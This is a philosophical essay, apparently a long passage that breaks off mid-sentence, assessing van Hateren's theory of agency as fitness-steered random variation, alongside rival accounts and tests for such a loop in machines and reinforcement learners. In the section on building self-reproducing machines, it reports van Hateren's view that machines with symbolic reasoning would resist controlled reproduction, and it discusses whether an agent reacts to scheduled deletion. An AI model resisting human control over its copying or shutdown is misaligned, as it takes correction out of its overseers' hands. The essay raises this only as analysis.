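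Van Hateren's claim also conflicts with his treatment of the swampman. He says that accuracy's power belongs to the most radical class of emergence, in which the parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them do not necessitate the emergent feature. Kim doubts that this should count as emergence, because two systems could then be identical molecule for molecule even though only one was a live mouse. Yet van Hateren holds that a duplicate such as the swampman, in identical surroundings, has the same fitness and the same estimating process as the original. If so, its estimate must be equally accurate and must give it the same chance of benefiting from that accuracy.

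### Whether a computer can reproduce it

The philosopher Mark Bedau counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if one can derive it by simulating the parts and their interactions. Van Hateren's own simulated contests reproduced the benefit of an accurate estimate, which suggests the benefit is only weakly emergent.

Bedau lets a simulation include chance events from outside, provided they don't depend on the system. Van Hateren thinks his loop fails this condition because the organism's estimate affects the random changes. But in his model, each step is a random draw that doesn't depend on the organism, multiplied by a typical size that the organism's state completely determines. We can therefore separate what chance contributes from what the organism contributes, even though their product drives everything that follows. A simulation reproduces the power in question, which is the general tendency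 for accuracy to raise fitness, though not one lineage's particular history.

A critic in *Biosemiotics* had suggested that an earlier version of the theory needed only weak emergence. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Clear and Understood Case of Strong Emergence*, replied that the loop produces causal powers that are not equivalent to the combined powers of the parts. This reply restates the claim, which still needs support from the argument from randomness.

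Another of van Hateren's papers, *Causal non-locality can arise from constrained replication* (2015), counts against strong emergence. Fundamental physics describes only local interactions, yet things spread over time or space, such as memories, seem to have effects. Van Hateren constructs a system from random noise, self-replication and elimination to show how strictly local interactions can give rise to such effects. If local interactions explain an effect, it is not strongly emergent.

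### The exclusion argument

Kim's best-known objection to strong emergence applies regardless of the details of the mechanism. Suppose that the accuracy of a cell's estimate causes the cell to divide more often. Each division already has a complete physical cause in the cell's chemistry and surroundings, so accuracy seems to add nothing. Accuracy may be part of that physical cause, in which case it is no extra power, or it may have no effect. The division might instead have two complete causes, as a man's death does when two fatal bullets hit him at the same moment, but it would be strange if this happened every time.

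Philosophers call this the *exclusion argument*, because the physical cause excludes the emergent one. Kim uses it against *downward causation*, the supposed power of a whole to affect its own parts. He thinks emergent properties would be pointless without downward causation, but that downward causation may also undermine them.

Van Hateren replies that accuracy and chemistry are complementary causes. Chemistry alters the rate of random variation, but this raises fitness only if the estimate is accurate, and accuracy has no effect without the chemistry. This is a good answer if "chemistry" means only the estimating process. But the physical causes also include everything that makes the organism fit or unfit, and these, together with the estimating process, determine how accurate the estimate is.

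Van Hateren's other reply is to reject *causal closure*, the principle that a physical event has a sufficient physical cause if it has a sufficient cause at all. He argues that this principle can't handle effects that are partly caused and partly random. But a defender of Kim can restate the principle to say that physical conditions fix the chance of every physical event. Van Hateren never suggests that accuracy shifts these chances away from what physics implies, and he insists that his mechanism agrees with standard science. The exclusion argument then works as before, except that the physical cause fixes the event's chance instead of being sufficient for the event.

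### A cause at its own level

If van Hateren's argument fails, it doesn't follow that the organism does nothing, because the organism acts through its molecules acting together, just as a choir sings through its members singing together. *Ontological novelty and emergence* makes a similar point about machines. A lawnmower can mow grass and a spark plug can't, but the lawnmower can do only what its parts can do when they are organised and interacting.

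There are also good reasons to describe causes at the level of the organism. If we replace a bacterium's sensor protein with a different one that produces the same signal, the bacterium varies as much as before, even though its molecules have changed. If we instead change the signal and leave almost every molecule in place, the amount of variation changes. Saying that the bacterium's estimate was low therefore identifies the fact that made the difference, which would be hard to find in a full list of its molecules.

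Some researchers try to measure this advantage. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that more than a dozen measures of causation can all be higher for a large-scale description of a system than for a small-scale one, especially when the small scale is noisy. One of these measures, *effective information*, is the number of bits a system's current state gives about its next state when the current state is set at random.

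A cell might have four chemical states, three in which it is fed and one in which it is starved. A fed cell jumps at random among the three fed states, and a starved cell stays starved. Setting one of the four states at random gives 0.81 bits of information about the next state, while setting only "fed" or "starved", with equal probability, gives 1 bit.

The coarse description gives a higher figure because it sets the starved state half the time, whereas the detailed one sets it only a quarter of the time. If both set it a quarter of the time, both give 0.81 bits, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the cell has an extra power. The 2022 paper finds that causal emergence is fairly robust to such choices, but in this small example the choice accounts for the whole difference between the two figures.

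On this weaker view, a bacterium is likely to escape from poisoned water because its estimate falls when its fitness does, even if its chemistry and surroundings fix the chances at every step. The bacterium is then a cause in the same sense as a lawnmower, so something else has to make it an agent.

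## Which accounts of agency admit such a system

A bacterium with steered variability but no foresight easily meets the least demanding definitions of an agent and clearly fails the most demanding ones. The definitions in between are more informative because they differ over whether random changes can count as actions the bacterium takes for its own purposes.

### Doing, responding and choosing

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent. The *minimal* concept requires only that a thing does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. Okasha takes this contrast from Dretske, who says that when a laboratory rat moves its paw towards a lever, the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat, whereas the cause is outside if a scientist moves the paw. By this standard, hearts and mitochondria are agents, and so is a bacterium that changes its behaviour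 at random.

A species is not an agent even in this sense. Okasha points out that extinction happens to a species when all its members die, and is not something the species does. A lineage also seems not to be an agent. When steered variability works through mutation, a parent with a low fitness estimate stays as it is, its offspring differ from it, and births and deaths determine what the lineage becomes. The parent does something when it copies its DNA with more errors, but no single organism searches for a better form. Van Hateren's case for agency is therefore stronger for changes in behaviour during one organism's life, and it makes sense to test the other accounts on those changes.

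In artificial intelligence, an *intelligent agent* is anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat is an example of the simplest kind, a "reflex agent", whose behaviour depends only on what it currently senses. More advanced kinds learn, pursue goals or plan ahead. The bacterium belongs near the bottom of this range. It responds to its surroundings by changing how much it varies at random, though two cells with the same estimate of fitness may behave quite differently.

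In economics, an agent is *rational* if its choices are consistent enough to look like an attempt to get the highest score on some scale. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. Researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects choose this consistently.

Under steered variability, a system's long-run behavior can look rational even though its individual changes do not. Suppose a system redraws its state uniformly at random, with a probability per tick of 0.05 in state A, 0.1 in state B and 0.5 in state C. In the long run, it spends twice as much time in A as in B, and five times as much in B as in C. These ratios stay the same whatever other states are available, which is the condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed for consistent choice when choices are partly random. But the system never chooses between the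 states. When it redraws in A, it is as likely to land in C as in B, whereas an agent that preferred A would have stayed there.

Finally, an *intentional* agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A bacterium does not qualify, whether it swims towards oxygen or changes at random, because it does not believe that there is oxygen ahead or that the change will help.

Okasha thinks the intelligent concept of agency comes closest to what biologists mean when they call organisms agents. But it also covers thermostats and an animal's immune system, so it does not explain what is special about whole organisms. Autonomy seems to be missing. *Agency as Internal Control* similarly counts only some systems with goals as agents, and distinguishes being directed at a goal from being self-directed.

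### A norm of the organism's own

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions for autonomy, which they regard as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer drawing the boundary, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norm, against which it can succeed or fail.

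Their examples show what each condition rules out. A gas in a container has no boundary of its own. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the tremor does not follow any norm. A bacterium that swims up a food gradient, guided by its own metabolism, meets all the conditions.

It is surprisingly hard to say what makes something the active source of an interaction. Supplying the energy can't be essential, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues' solution uses three equations:

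$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p = H_T(S),\quad p\in Q.$$

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. Q stands for all the conditions that shape how the two affect each other, and p for the conditions that the system can change during some period T. The equations for S and E treat the system and the environment alike, but the equation for p includes only the system's influence. For example, a diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

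The bacterium fits this scheme, except that its state determines only the typical size of the change in p, and chance determines the rest. As long as the randomness arises inside the cell, the cell is still the source of the change. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent's actions must come from the whole agent rather than be triggered by one isolated module. An estimate that drew on the cell's entire physiology would meet this requirement better than an emergency response to DNA damage.

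The condition about norms is harder to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues presuppose that an agent's interactions are not "random or arbitrary", and a random change in a bacterium looks more like a tremor than like swimming towards food. But suppose a tremor grew stronger when a person was short of sugar, jolted them about the house, and faded once they had eaten. The strength of the tremor would depend on what the body needed, and the person would tend to end up near food, even though no single jerk had a purpose. Similarly, a norm can govern how much the bacterium varies without governing which change it makes. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as regulation that helps to sustain the system, so the bacterium's control over its variability seems to qualify even though no single change does.

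However, Barandiaran and colleagues derive the most basic norms from what a system needs to stay in existence, whereas van Hateren's norm is fitness, or expected reproduction, and the two can conflict. In *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, suffer liver damage and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. A mating male may therefore do well at reproducing while failing badly to maintain himself.

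The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio develop the idea of self-maintenance further. As Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, their organisational account treats a living thing as a network of parts that produce and maintain one another. A cell's membrane, for example, keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help to make the membrane. In their account, agency belongs to the parts that regulate how the whole system interacts with its surroundings, such as the flagellum that moves a bacterium towards food.

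On this account, steered changes in behaviour would count as agency if the cell maintains the machinery that produces them and that machinery helps keep the cell alive. The changes could still count even if most of them do harm, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though most never reach one. Mutations in a cell's offspring would not count, because they do nothing to maintain the parent.

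Self-maintenance alone is not enough for Barandiaran (2025) either, in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*. A tornado keeps itself going as long as energy flows through it, and it can change its surroundings drastically, but Barandiaran does not call it a full agent. Such patterns usually don't last long and have little capacity to adapt.

Fulda objects that the organisational account ties failure too closely to ceasing to exist. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it doesn't die. A fitness estimate could help because it comes in degrees, so a missed insect can count as a small failure that slightly lowers the animal's prospects. But this would mean measuring failure against reproduction instead of survival.

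### Doing what the situation requires

Denis Walsh and Fulda define agency by how a system behaves, not by how it is built. On their ecological account, an agent has a repertoire of responses and favours those that serve its goals in the circumstances. The features of a situation that help or hinder the agent are its *affordances*. Glucose in a jar is only a chemical, but it affords nourishment to a bacterium that can digest it.

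The main test is whether the system would have acted differently if its goal had required it. A cheetah turns left when the gazelle it is chasing jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. Suppose that only change A can get the bacterium out of trouble, and it happens to make that change. If only change B would have worked, the bacterium would have been no more likely to make B at that moment. But it would not have stayed long with A, and would probably have ended up with B after further changes. Similarly, the ten-state system spends the same share of its time in the good state, whichever of the ten that is. Where the bacterium settles therefore depends on what the situation requires, but which change it makes at each step does not.

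Fulda's discussion of swimming suggests that such a pattern might be enough for agency. It treats a bacterium's whole route to glucose, including its random tumbles, as the response that the goal requires. But the bacterium is an easier case to count as agency, because it swims for longer when it is heading in a good direction.

A closer comparison is *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that Fulda offers as an example of agency. When something keeps irritating it, it switches between several avoidance behaviours in a non-random order. If a *Stentor* instead switched between them at random, and did so less as the irritation eased, this would be steered variability. It would be strange if losing the fixed order stopped it from being an agent. The ecological account allows borderline cases, and this seems to be one.

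Fulda wants to combine this account with the organisational one by first identifying agency from behaviour and then explaining what produces it in living things. Fulda's model for this is viscosity. Physicists can describe how honey, water and milk resist flowing without referring to their very different molecules. If agency is similar, steered variability is only one possible way to produce it. An organism that behaved the same way by other means would be just as much an agent, which conflicts with van Hateren's view that agency depends on this particular loop.

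The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that actions are movements that the agent guides, and that very simple animals can guide theirs. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings. Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill can leave the controls alone and still be in control, because she would steer or brake if necessary.

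An organism that is doing well resembles this driver, since it changes little but would change more if conditions got worse. But the driver would steer away from an obstacle, whereas the organism would only vary more, in no particular direction. Frankfurt expects guidance to compensate for interference with a movement, and more variation does not do this until one of the changes happens to help. He also denies that people guide every useful movement of their bodies. A mechanism in the eye widens the pupils in dim light, and the bacterium's control over its variability may be more like that.

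In 2009, Tyler Burge proposed another account of primitive agency, meant to apply to whole organisms but not to their parts, and to exclude bacteria. An animal with steered variability could still be a primitive agent in this sense, but presumably because it can coordinate its whole body, which it could do without the loop.

### Acting for reasons

Most philosophers of action set a more demanding standard for agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory grew out of Donald Davidson's work. It holds that people act intentionally when suitable mental states, such as beliefs and desires, cause their behaviour in the right way. Unintentional actions depend on intentional ones. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still your action because you turned on the light intentionally.

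In this tradition, a reason for acting typically combines a goal with a belief about how to achieve it. A thirsty person wants a drink and believes that the tap works. Read generously, a low fitness estimate might stand in for wanting to do better. But nothing in the bacterium corresponds to the belief about the tap, because it has no information about which change would help. Even if van Hateren is right that the estimate is about fitness, that does not supply the missing belief, since an organism can have a state that is about something without being able to reason with it.

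Steered variability also has difficulty meeting the requirement that mental states cause behaviour "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire caused what he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Steered variability works rather like the climber's nerves, because a bad state causes a disturbance that happens to bring relief. Evolution may have preserved the bacterium's disturbances because they often help, but that does not make them actions done for a reason.

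Some philosophers reject the standard theory and hold that agency is a power to initiate actions, sometimes spontaneously and for no reason. They think that the agent itself, or an uncaused act of will, starts the action, and that no sequence of states and events could amount to this. Van Hateren's loop is a sequence of states and events, some of them random, so these philosophers would not accept it as agency, even though his definition of agency as an ability to initiate behaviour sounds much closer to their view than to the standard theory.

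A system that fails to meet the standard theory may still be an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can read the theory as covering only intentional agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds.

### Van Hateren's narrower use

Several of these accounts would count a bacterium as an agent, but none would do so because of its steered variability. The table treats these two questions separately, for a bacterium with the usual abilities to feed, repair itself and swim towards food.

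| Account | Is steered variability a form of agency? | Is the bacterium an agent without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligent agent | Yes, of the simplest kind | Yes |
| Rational agent | Only as a long-run pattern | Doubtful |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Yes, but no single change is an action | Yes |
| Organisational | Yes, if it helps maintain the cell | Yes |
| Ecological | Borderline | Yes |
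| Frankfurt's guidance | Doubtful | Perhaps |
| Burge's primitive agency | Not in a bacterium | No |
| Standard theory | No | No |
| Van Hateren | Yes | No, in the narrow sense |

Van Hateren reserves agency for changes whose consequences the organism can't foresee, so a cell that maintained itself without anything steering its random variation would not be an agent in this narrow sense. Swimming towards food, Barandiaran and colleagues' model case of agency, would count as largely automatic under the same restriction. The disagreement may not concern many organisms, because van Hateren thinks that this kind of agency appears to be present in all current forms of life. It matters more for artificial cells and for deciding which parts of an organism's behaviour are its actions.

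Other biologists also exclude automatic behaviour. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues do not count it as agency when an amoeba divides on reaching a certain mass, because the cell has no choice about it. They do count a slime mould's path through a maze, which they regard as in some sense optional. They suggest that an agent's varied responses may not be due merely to chance, and ask whether cells do anything that remains unexplained after researchers have considered every relevant factor. In a bacterium with steered variability, only chance would remain unexplained. Newman and colleagues therefore agree with van Hateren that routines are not enough for agency, but probably not that randomness can supply what is missing.

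Defenders of self-maintaining systems can reply that van Hateren has agency backwards. On his narrow use of the term, an organism shows the most agency when nothing it knows how to do is working, and the least when it has a good response to everything. We don't usually think that a strong swimmer who reaches the shore with practised strokes is less of an agent than someone thrashing about in deep water.

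They can also point out that the loop depends on self-maintenance. Unlike the homeostat, a bacterium has something at stake, but only because it has to keep rebuilding itself, which it would have to do even without a fitness estimate.

Van Hateren could answer that self-maintenance may be as mechanical as a clock that winds itself. An inherited routine only repeats what worked for the organism's ancestors, while random variation can produce something none of them did. This difference is real, and it explains why he looks for agency beyond inherited routines. But the luck objection applies to this part of the process, because chance produces the novelty. The organism contributes its control over how much it varies, and that control is also inherited and automatic. It is hard to see why this regulation should count as agency if the regulation of swimming does not.

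### Whether agency explains anything in biology

Some critics think the concept of agency does not belong in biology. In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that agency is a psychological concept, useful for humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex brains. They mainly dispute the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither natural selection nor underlying mechanisms can explain.

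Some argue that explanations in terms of an organism's goals are often circular. We watch what an organism does, infer a goal from it, and then use the goal to explain what we saw. A reliable outcome is not enough to identify a goal, because animals reliably die, from many starting points and despite disturbances, yet death is not considered their goal. For a goal to explain anything, it has to correspond to something researchers can detect independently of the outcome.

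DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can test whether "the whole organism" caused something. An experimenter can move, squeeze or destroy a whole yeast cell, but the effects are very unspecific. Any more precise experiment alters a part or a property of the cell and reveals an ordinary mechanism. In their example of a healing wound, saying that the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't help us predict when healing will fail, whereas research on clotting, inflammation and cell growth might.

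They are also unconvinced that bacteria have a little agency and humans have a lot. Flight evolved gradually, but that doesn't mean the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism or selection, because agency is a phenomenon that needs explaining. Biologists still talk about photosynthesis although they can describe it as light absorption and electron transfer. Natural selection may have given animals eyes, but nobody can explain vision without optics and neuroscience. Similarly, selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why one fox gives up early or why a hare suddenly turns. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how an animal combines hunger, danger, tiredness and terrain into a decision.

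Ball is right that a phenomenon does not become unreal when we discover how it works. But biologists have no agreed way to tell whether a cell is an agent, though they have one for telling whether a leaf is photosynthesising. Ball's reply also abandons the claim that DiFrisco and Gawne mainly attack, which is that agency is opposed to mechanistic explanation. He says that some advocates of agency make this claim and that others, including him, do not.

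The dispute continued in *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. In it, the biologist Sonia Sultan says that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood the proposal she had made in 2022 with Walsh and the biologist Armin Moczek. Sultan, Walsh and Moczek had defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. Sultan insists that agency in this sense is not "spooky" and involves no conscious desire or intention, and that the claim that it is widespread can be tested.

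DiFrisco argues that the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about beliefs, freedom and deliberation. In his view, saying that a cell "decides" is only shorthand for the mechanism that determines its behaviour. Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. Moreno answers that organisms can also change the conditions they face.

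Sultan's definition seems to apply to every living thing almost automatically, because an organism that did not regulate itself at all in response to conditions would soon die. It is therefore unclear what result would count against her definition, and a useful test would need a narrower claim. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell accepts that agency has to become part of a proper scientific theory, and Potter suggests starting with ways to measure its different dimensions. Quanta Magazine reports that nothing like such a theory exists yet.

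### Whether a measurable loop escapes the charge

Van Hateren's proposal is narrower than Sultan's, and it could be false of many organisms or of all of them. It also provides a goal that corresponds to something other than the outcome, which DiFrisco and Gawne say is missing. If a cell has a fitness estimate, experimenters could in principle raise that estimate while leaving the cell in poisoned water. The theory predicts that the cell would then vary less, even though still in danger. This prediction isn't circular, because it doesn't infer the goal from where the cell ends up.

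This advantage depends on being able to change the estimate alone, as experimenters could if it were a single sensor protein like the one in Himeoka and Kaneko's model. If the estimate is spread over the cell's whole physiology, the objection to whole-organism causes applies again.

But even a successful test would not refute DiFrisco and Gawne. They think feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection can explain what others attribute to agency, and a fitness estimate that controls random variation would be such a mechanism. They also accept that chance can help move a cell between stable states, so the randomness would not count against their view. Replacing "agency" with "steered variability" would not change any prediction about the cell. Agency would involve something beyond ordinary mechanisms if the accuracy of the estimate were a strongly emergent cause, but van Hateren's arguments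 do not establish that it is.

Whether the mechanism exists is a separate dispute from whether an organism that has it should be called an agent. Suppose researchers found a protein in yeast whose level closely followed the cell's expected reproduction under many kinds of stress, and showed that it controlled how much the cell varied at random. That would largely settle whether the mechanism exists. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept every result and still refuse to call the yeast an agent, while Moreno and Mossio would call it one even without those results. If careful searches found no such mechanism in any organism, van Hateren would have to conclude that organisms are not agents in his narrow sense, but the other accounts would be unaffected.

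The choice of word is not entirely arbitrary, because some descriptions are more useful than others. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* notes that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones. Levin and Resnik would judge such descriptions partly by whether they help researchers discover new abilities. Calling the bacterium an agent might encourage researchers to give it a problem none of its ancestors faced and see whether it solves it. The word could also mislead them, because we normally expect an agent to try the most promising option first, and a bacterium with steered variability cannot tell which option that is.

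## What would count as evidence of agency in an artificial system

Nobody has isolated a fitness estimate in a living cell, but an engineer could write one into a program, read its value at every step, change it and run the program again. That makes van Hateren's mechanism much easier to study in machines than in cells. A machine with the mechanism still might not be an agent, and van Hateren doubts that a machine built for an ordinary engineering purpose could have goals of its own.

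### What a machine would need

Van Hateren names three problems an engineer would have to solve. The machine must reproduce by itself, which includes gathering the materials and energy. Its initial design must allow useful changes to continue indefinitely. It also needs, from the start, a working fitness estimate that steers its random changes and can itself evolve and learn.

Reproduction is on the list because most random changes are harmful. Among organisms, nearly all variants die, but the few that succeed multiply quickly enough to save the lineage. Steering alters only the size of random changes, and van Hateren argues that such an indirect influence works only if something amplifies the successes this strongly. That may explain why the loop would evolve, but the loop can run without reproduction. The ten-state system, for example, favours its slow state even though it never copies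 itself.

Robots that evolve in a laboratory don't meet these conditions. Engineers test many variants of a robot and copy the ones that do best. In one project that van Hateren cites, designs that moved faster across a flat surface were copied more often. The experimenters chose speed as the goal, and the robots could not change it. In animals, speed is favored only while it helps them reproduce, so a lineage that became fast can become slow again if slower animals have more offspring.

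Suppose the engineers make each robot measure its own speed, and its design mutates more when the robot is slow. If the robots also reproduce on their own, speed may have little to do with how many copies they make. In that case, the speed measurement is not an estimate of fitness, and on van Hateren's account it isn't about fitness either.

If people copy only the fast robots, however, speed largely determines a robot's expected number of copies, so the reading does track fitness. Van Hateren mentions human control of copying but doesn't draw this conclusion. A dairy cow's expected reproduction also depends on a farmer's decisions, but that doesn't make her fitness estimate, if she has one, any less her own.

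A goal that engineers assign may not last. In a self-reproducing robot, the part that registers success can mutate like any other. Suppose the assigned goal is speed, but in one robot in a million this part tracks reproduction instead, and these robots multiply 10% faster per generation than the rest. After about 145 generations, they would be as numerous as the others. Van Hateren expects this drift to be slow in simple agents and much faster in intelligent ones, which keep changing their subgoals within a lifetime. Engineers might shield the assigned goal from change, but he is unsure they could keep doing so. He also thinks shielding might prevent the machines from adjusting their symbols to one another as they communicate.

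Van Hateren concludes that there are compelling reasons not to build such machines, even if it becomes possible. Machines that reproduced freely would occasionally multiply like a plague or die out in waves. They would compete with living things, including people, and nothing would tie their goal of reproducing to human purposes. He thinks it would presumably be unethical to control the reproduction of machines that can reason with symbols, as farmers do with their animals, and that the machines would resist.

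### Programs that resemble the loop

Some existing kinds of program change more or less depending on how well they are doing, without reproducing in van Hateren's sense.

An *evolution strategy* is a search method that makes random changes to a list of numbers and keeps the changes that improve it. In one classic version, the program makes larger changes if more than a fifth of its recent changes were improvements, and smaller ones otherwise. This is almost the reverse of steered variability, because repeated failure leads to smaller changes. Frequent success suggests that the program is on a long slope, where larger steps help, while rare success suggests that it is close to a peak. The step size therefore depends on the rate of improvement, not on how good the present solution is. In another version, each solution has its own step size, which its offspring inherit with mutations. Useful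 step sizes then spread along with the solutions they produce, much as mutator genes do.

A *reinforcement learner* learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the designer's code calculates. To discover better actions, it sometimes tries one at random. Many learners do this less often over time, on a fixed schedule, so reward doesn't steer the amount of variation. But a designer could make the share of random actions depend on recent reward, for example 50% when average reward is near 0 and 5% when it is near 1. This comes much closer to van Hateren's loop. The learner keeps the running average internally, though the designer decides what earns a reward.

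The third case is an agent built on a language model. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, models an agent as a language model together with the information it receives and the tools it can use. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution,

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}_{t-1}),$$

where G is the goal, T the available tools and C the context so far. In this scheme the system itself formulates the high-level goal, but it does so from a research problem that somebody has given it.

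Programmers often have coding agents test the code they write and revise it when a test fails. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes a similar rule in its prompt for an agent playing a game of scientific discovery: "If the last action failed, change strategy." The agent's changes are hardly random, however, because the prompt also tells it to consider which hypothesis or measurement it needs and to write a prediction of the state along with its action.

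| Program | Who sets the goal? | Where is the success signal? | Does failure increase undirected change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy with the one-fifth rule | The programmer | A count of improvements, inside the program | No: it makes the steps smaller |
| Evolution strategy with inherited step sizes | The programmer | No separate signal: selection adjusts the steps | Not directly |
| Reinforcement learner that explores less as reward rises | The designer of the reward | A running average, inside the learner | Yes |
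| Language-model agent that revises after failed tests | The user and the author of the prompt | Mainly in the text it receives | It increases change, but most of the change has a direction |

Only the reinforcement learner clearly has the loop. Like the homeostat, it would count as having a goal by van Hateren's original reasoning, but nothing happens to it if its reward stays low.

### Telling the estimate from success

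If a program's code is unavailable or too complicated to read, researchers would need experiments. The most direct one is to falsify the program's internal estimate of fitness while leaving its real success unchanged.

In a program that works like the ten-state system, an experimenter can test whether the internal reading controls variability by fixing the reading at "good". If it does, the program will redraw about 5 times in 100 ticks whatever state it is in, and spend only 10% of its time in the good state. If success affects variability by a route that bypasses the reading, the program will still redraw about 26 times in 100 ticks and spend 53% of its time in the good state.

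The experimenter could add 10 points to every reward the reinforcement learner receives. If all attempts at the task last equally long, the extra points don't change which actions are best. But a learner that explores less as its average reward rises would explore very little, even if it had learned almost nothing.

A language-model agent is harder to deceive. If an experimenter tells it that a working program has failed its tests, it may rewrite the program, which would show that the report affects how much the agent changes the program. But a capable agent may run the tests again, find nothing wrong and leave the program unchanged. Its estimate of success would then draw on several sources, and the experimenter would have to falsify all of them or find where the agent combines them.

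#### Changing what counts as success

If the designer reverses the reward, a reinforcement learner that is still training will gradually reverse its behaviour, which confirms that its goal depends on the designer's code. To test whether a system can revise its own goal, an experimenter should keep the scoring rule fixed and change what keeps the system running.

For example, a robot might vary its behaviour less when it moves fast, even though moving fast now wears out its motors. If its estimate of fitness came to favour slower movement without anyone rewriting the rule, the robot would have revised its goal in response to its own prospects. A single bacterium might well fail this test too.

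Psychologists use a related test called *outcome devaluation*, which *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) mentions as a way to study how a system controls its behaviour. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unappealing in a separate session, and then returns the rat to the lever without giving it any food. A rat that now presses less must be connecting the lever with the food and the food with its new value, whereas a rat that presses out of habit carries on. A system with only steered variability would also carry on, because nothing has yet lowered its estimate of fitness. The test therefore detects a simple kind of foresight, which van Hateren's mechanism does not need.

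#### Comparing whole records

Researchers could also compare a program's record of choices with what a fixed amount of randomness would produce, as van Hateren did for simulated lines of descent. In machine learning, though, a preset schedule for reducing randomness is a more plausible alternative explanation than a fixed amount. Under such a schedule, exploration falls during training while reward rises, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other.

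Changing the task halfway through would distinguish a learner whose randomness follows a timetable from one whose randomness depends on its internal estimate of fitness. When reward collapses, the first keeps making, say, 5% of its choices at random, while the second goes back to 50%. If 10 of the next 20 choices are random, that result is about 16 million times more likely from the second learner than from the first.

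#### Looking inside

The success signal is easy to find when a programmer has written it as a separate variable. In a trained neural network nobody has labelled it, so researchers would have to look for a pattern of activity that tracks success, alter the pattern, and check whether the system's variability changes. Without altering it, they couldn't tell whether the pattern influences variability or is only an effect of doing well.

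MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, see advantages in reverse engineering what a network has learned. This might show which outcomes the network is directed at, and the conclusions might still hold when its circumstances change. At the time, they thought such methods were at an early stage and behavioural measures were more practical.

Even a system that passed all these tests might have nothing at stake. An experimenter could look for a stake by scheduling the program for deletion and checking whether its fitness estimate falls. The reinforcement learner's average reward would not change. A language-model agent that read about the deletion might well behave differently, but it has learned from a great deal of human writing about death and survival, so it could be reproducing how people respond to such news. Its reaction would be weak evidence that its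 survival mattered to it.

### Formal definitions of an agent

Computer scientists have tried to define agency precisely enough to test for it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

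In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%,$$

compared with 30% if it tries to go left. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, trying to go left would be better. A mouse that switched after learning about the change, perhaps over repeated trials, would count as an agent.

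A thermostat fails this test because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A learner's acquired behaviour generally stops adapting once training ends, so they count the training process as the agent.

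Steered variability is a borderline case here, as it was on the ecological account, because when a different state becomes good, the system settles somewhere else but keeps the same rule for changing. If sugar became harmful and a bacterium's estimate of fitness still rose with sugar, the cell would be like the thermostat. Its lineage would be like the thermostat together with its designers, because selection could change the estimate.

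Language models raise the same problem. A model whose training has finished can still respond when told that the command for moving north now moves it south. We could say that it has adapted its behaviour, or that it is applying the same fixed rule to a new message.

#### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues put a number on goal-directedness. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, more or less competently, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores

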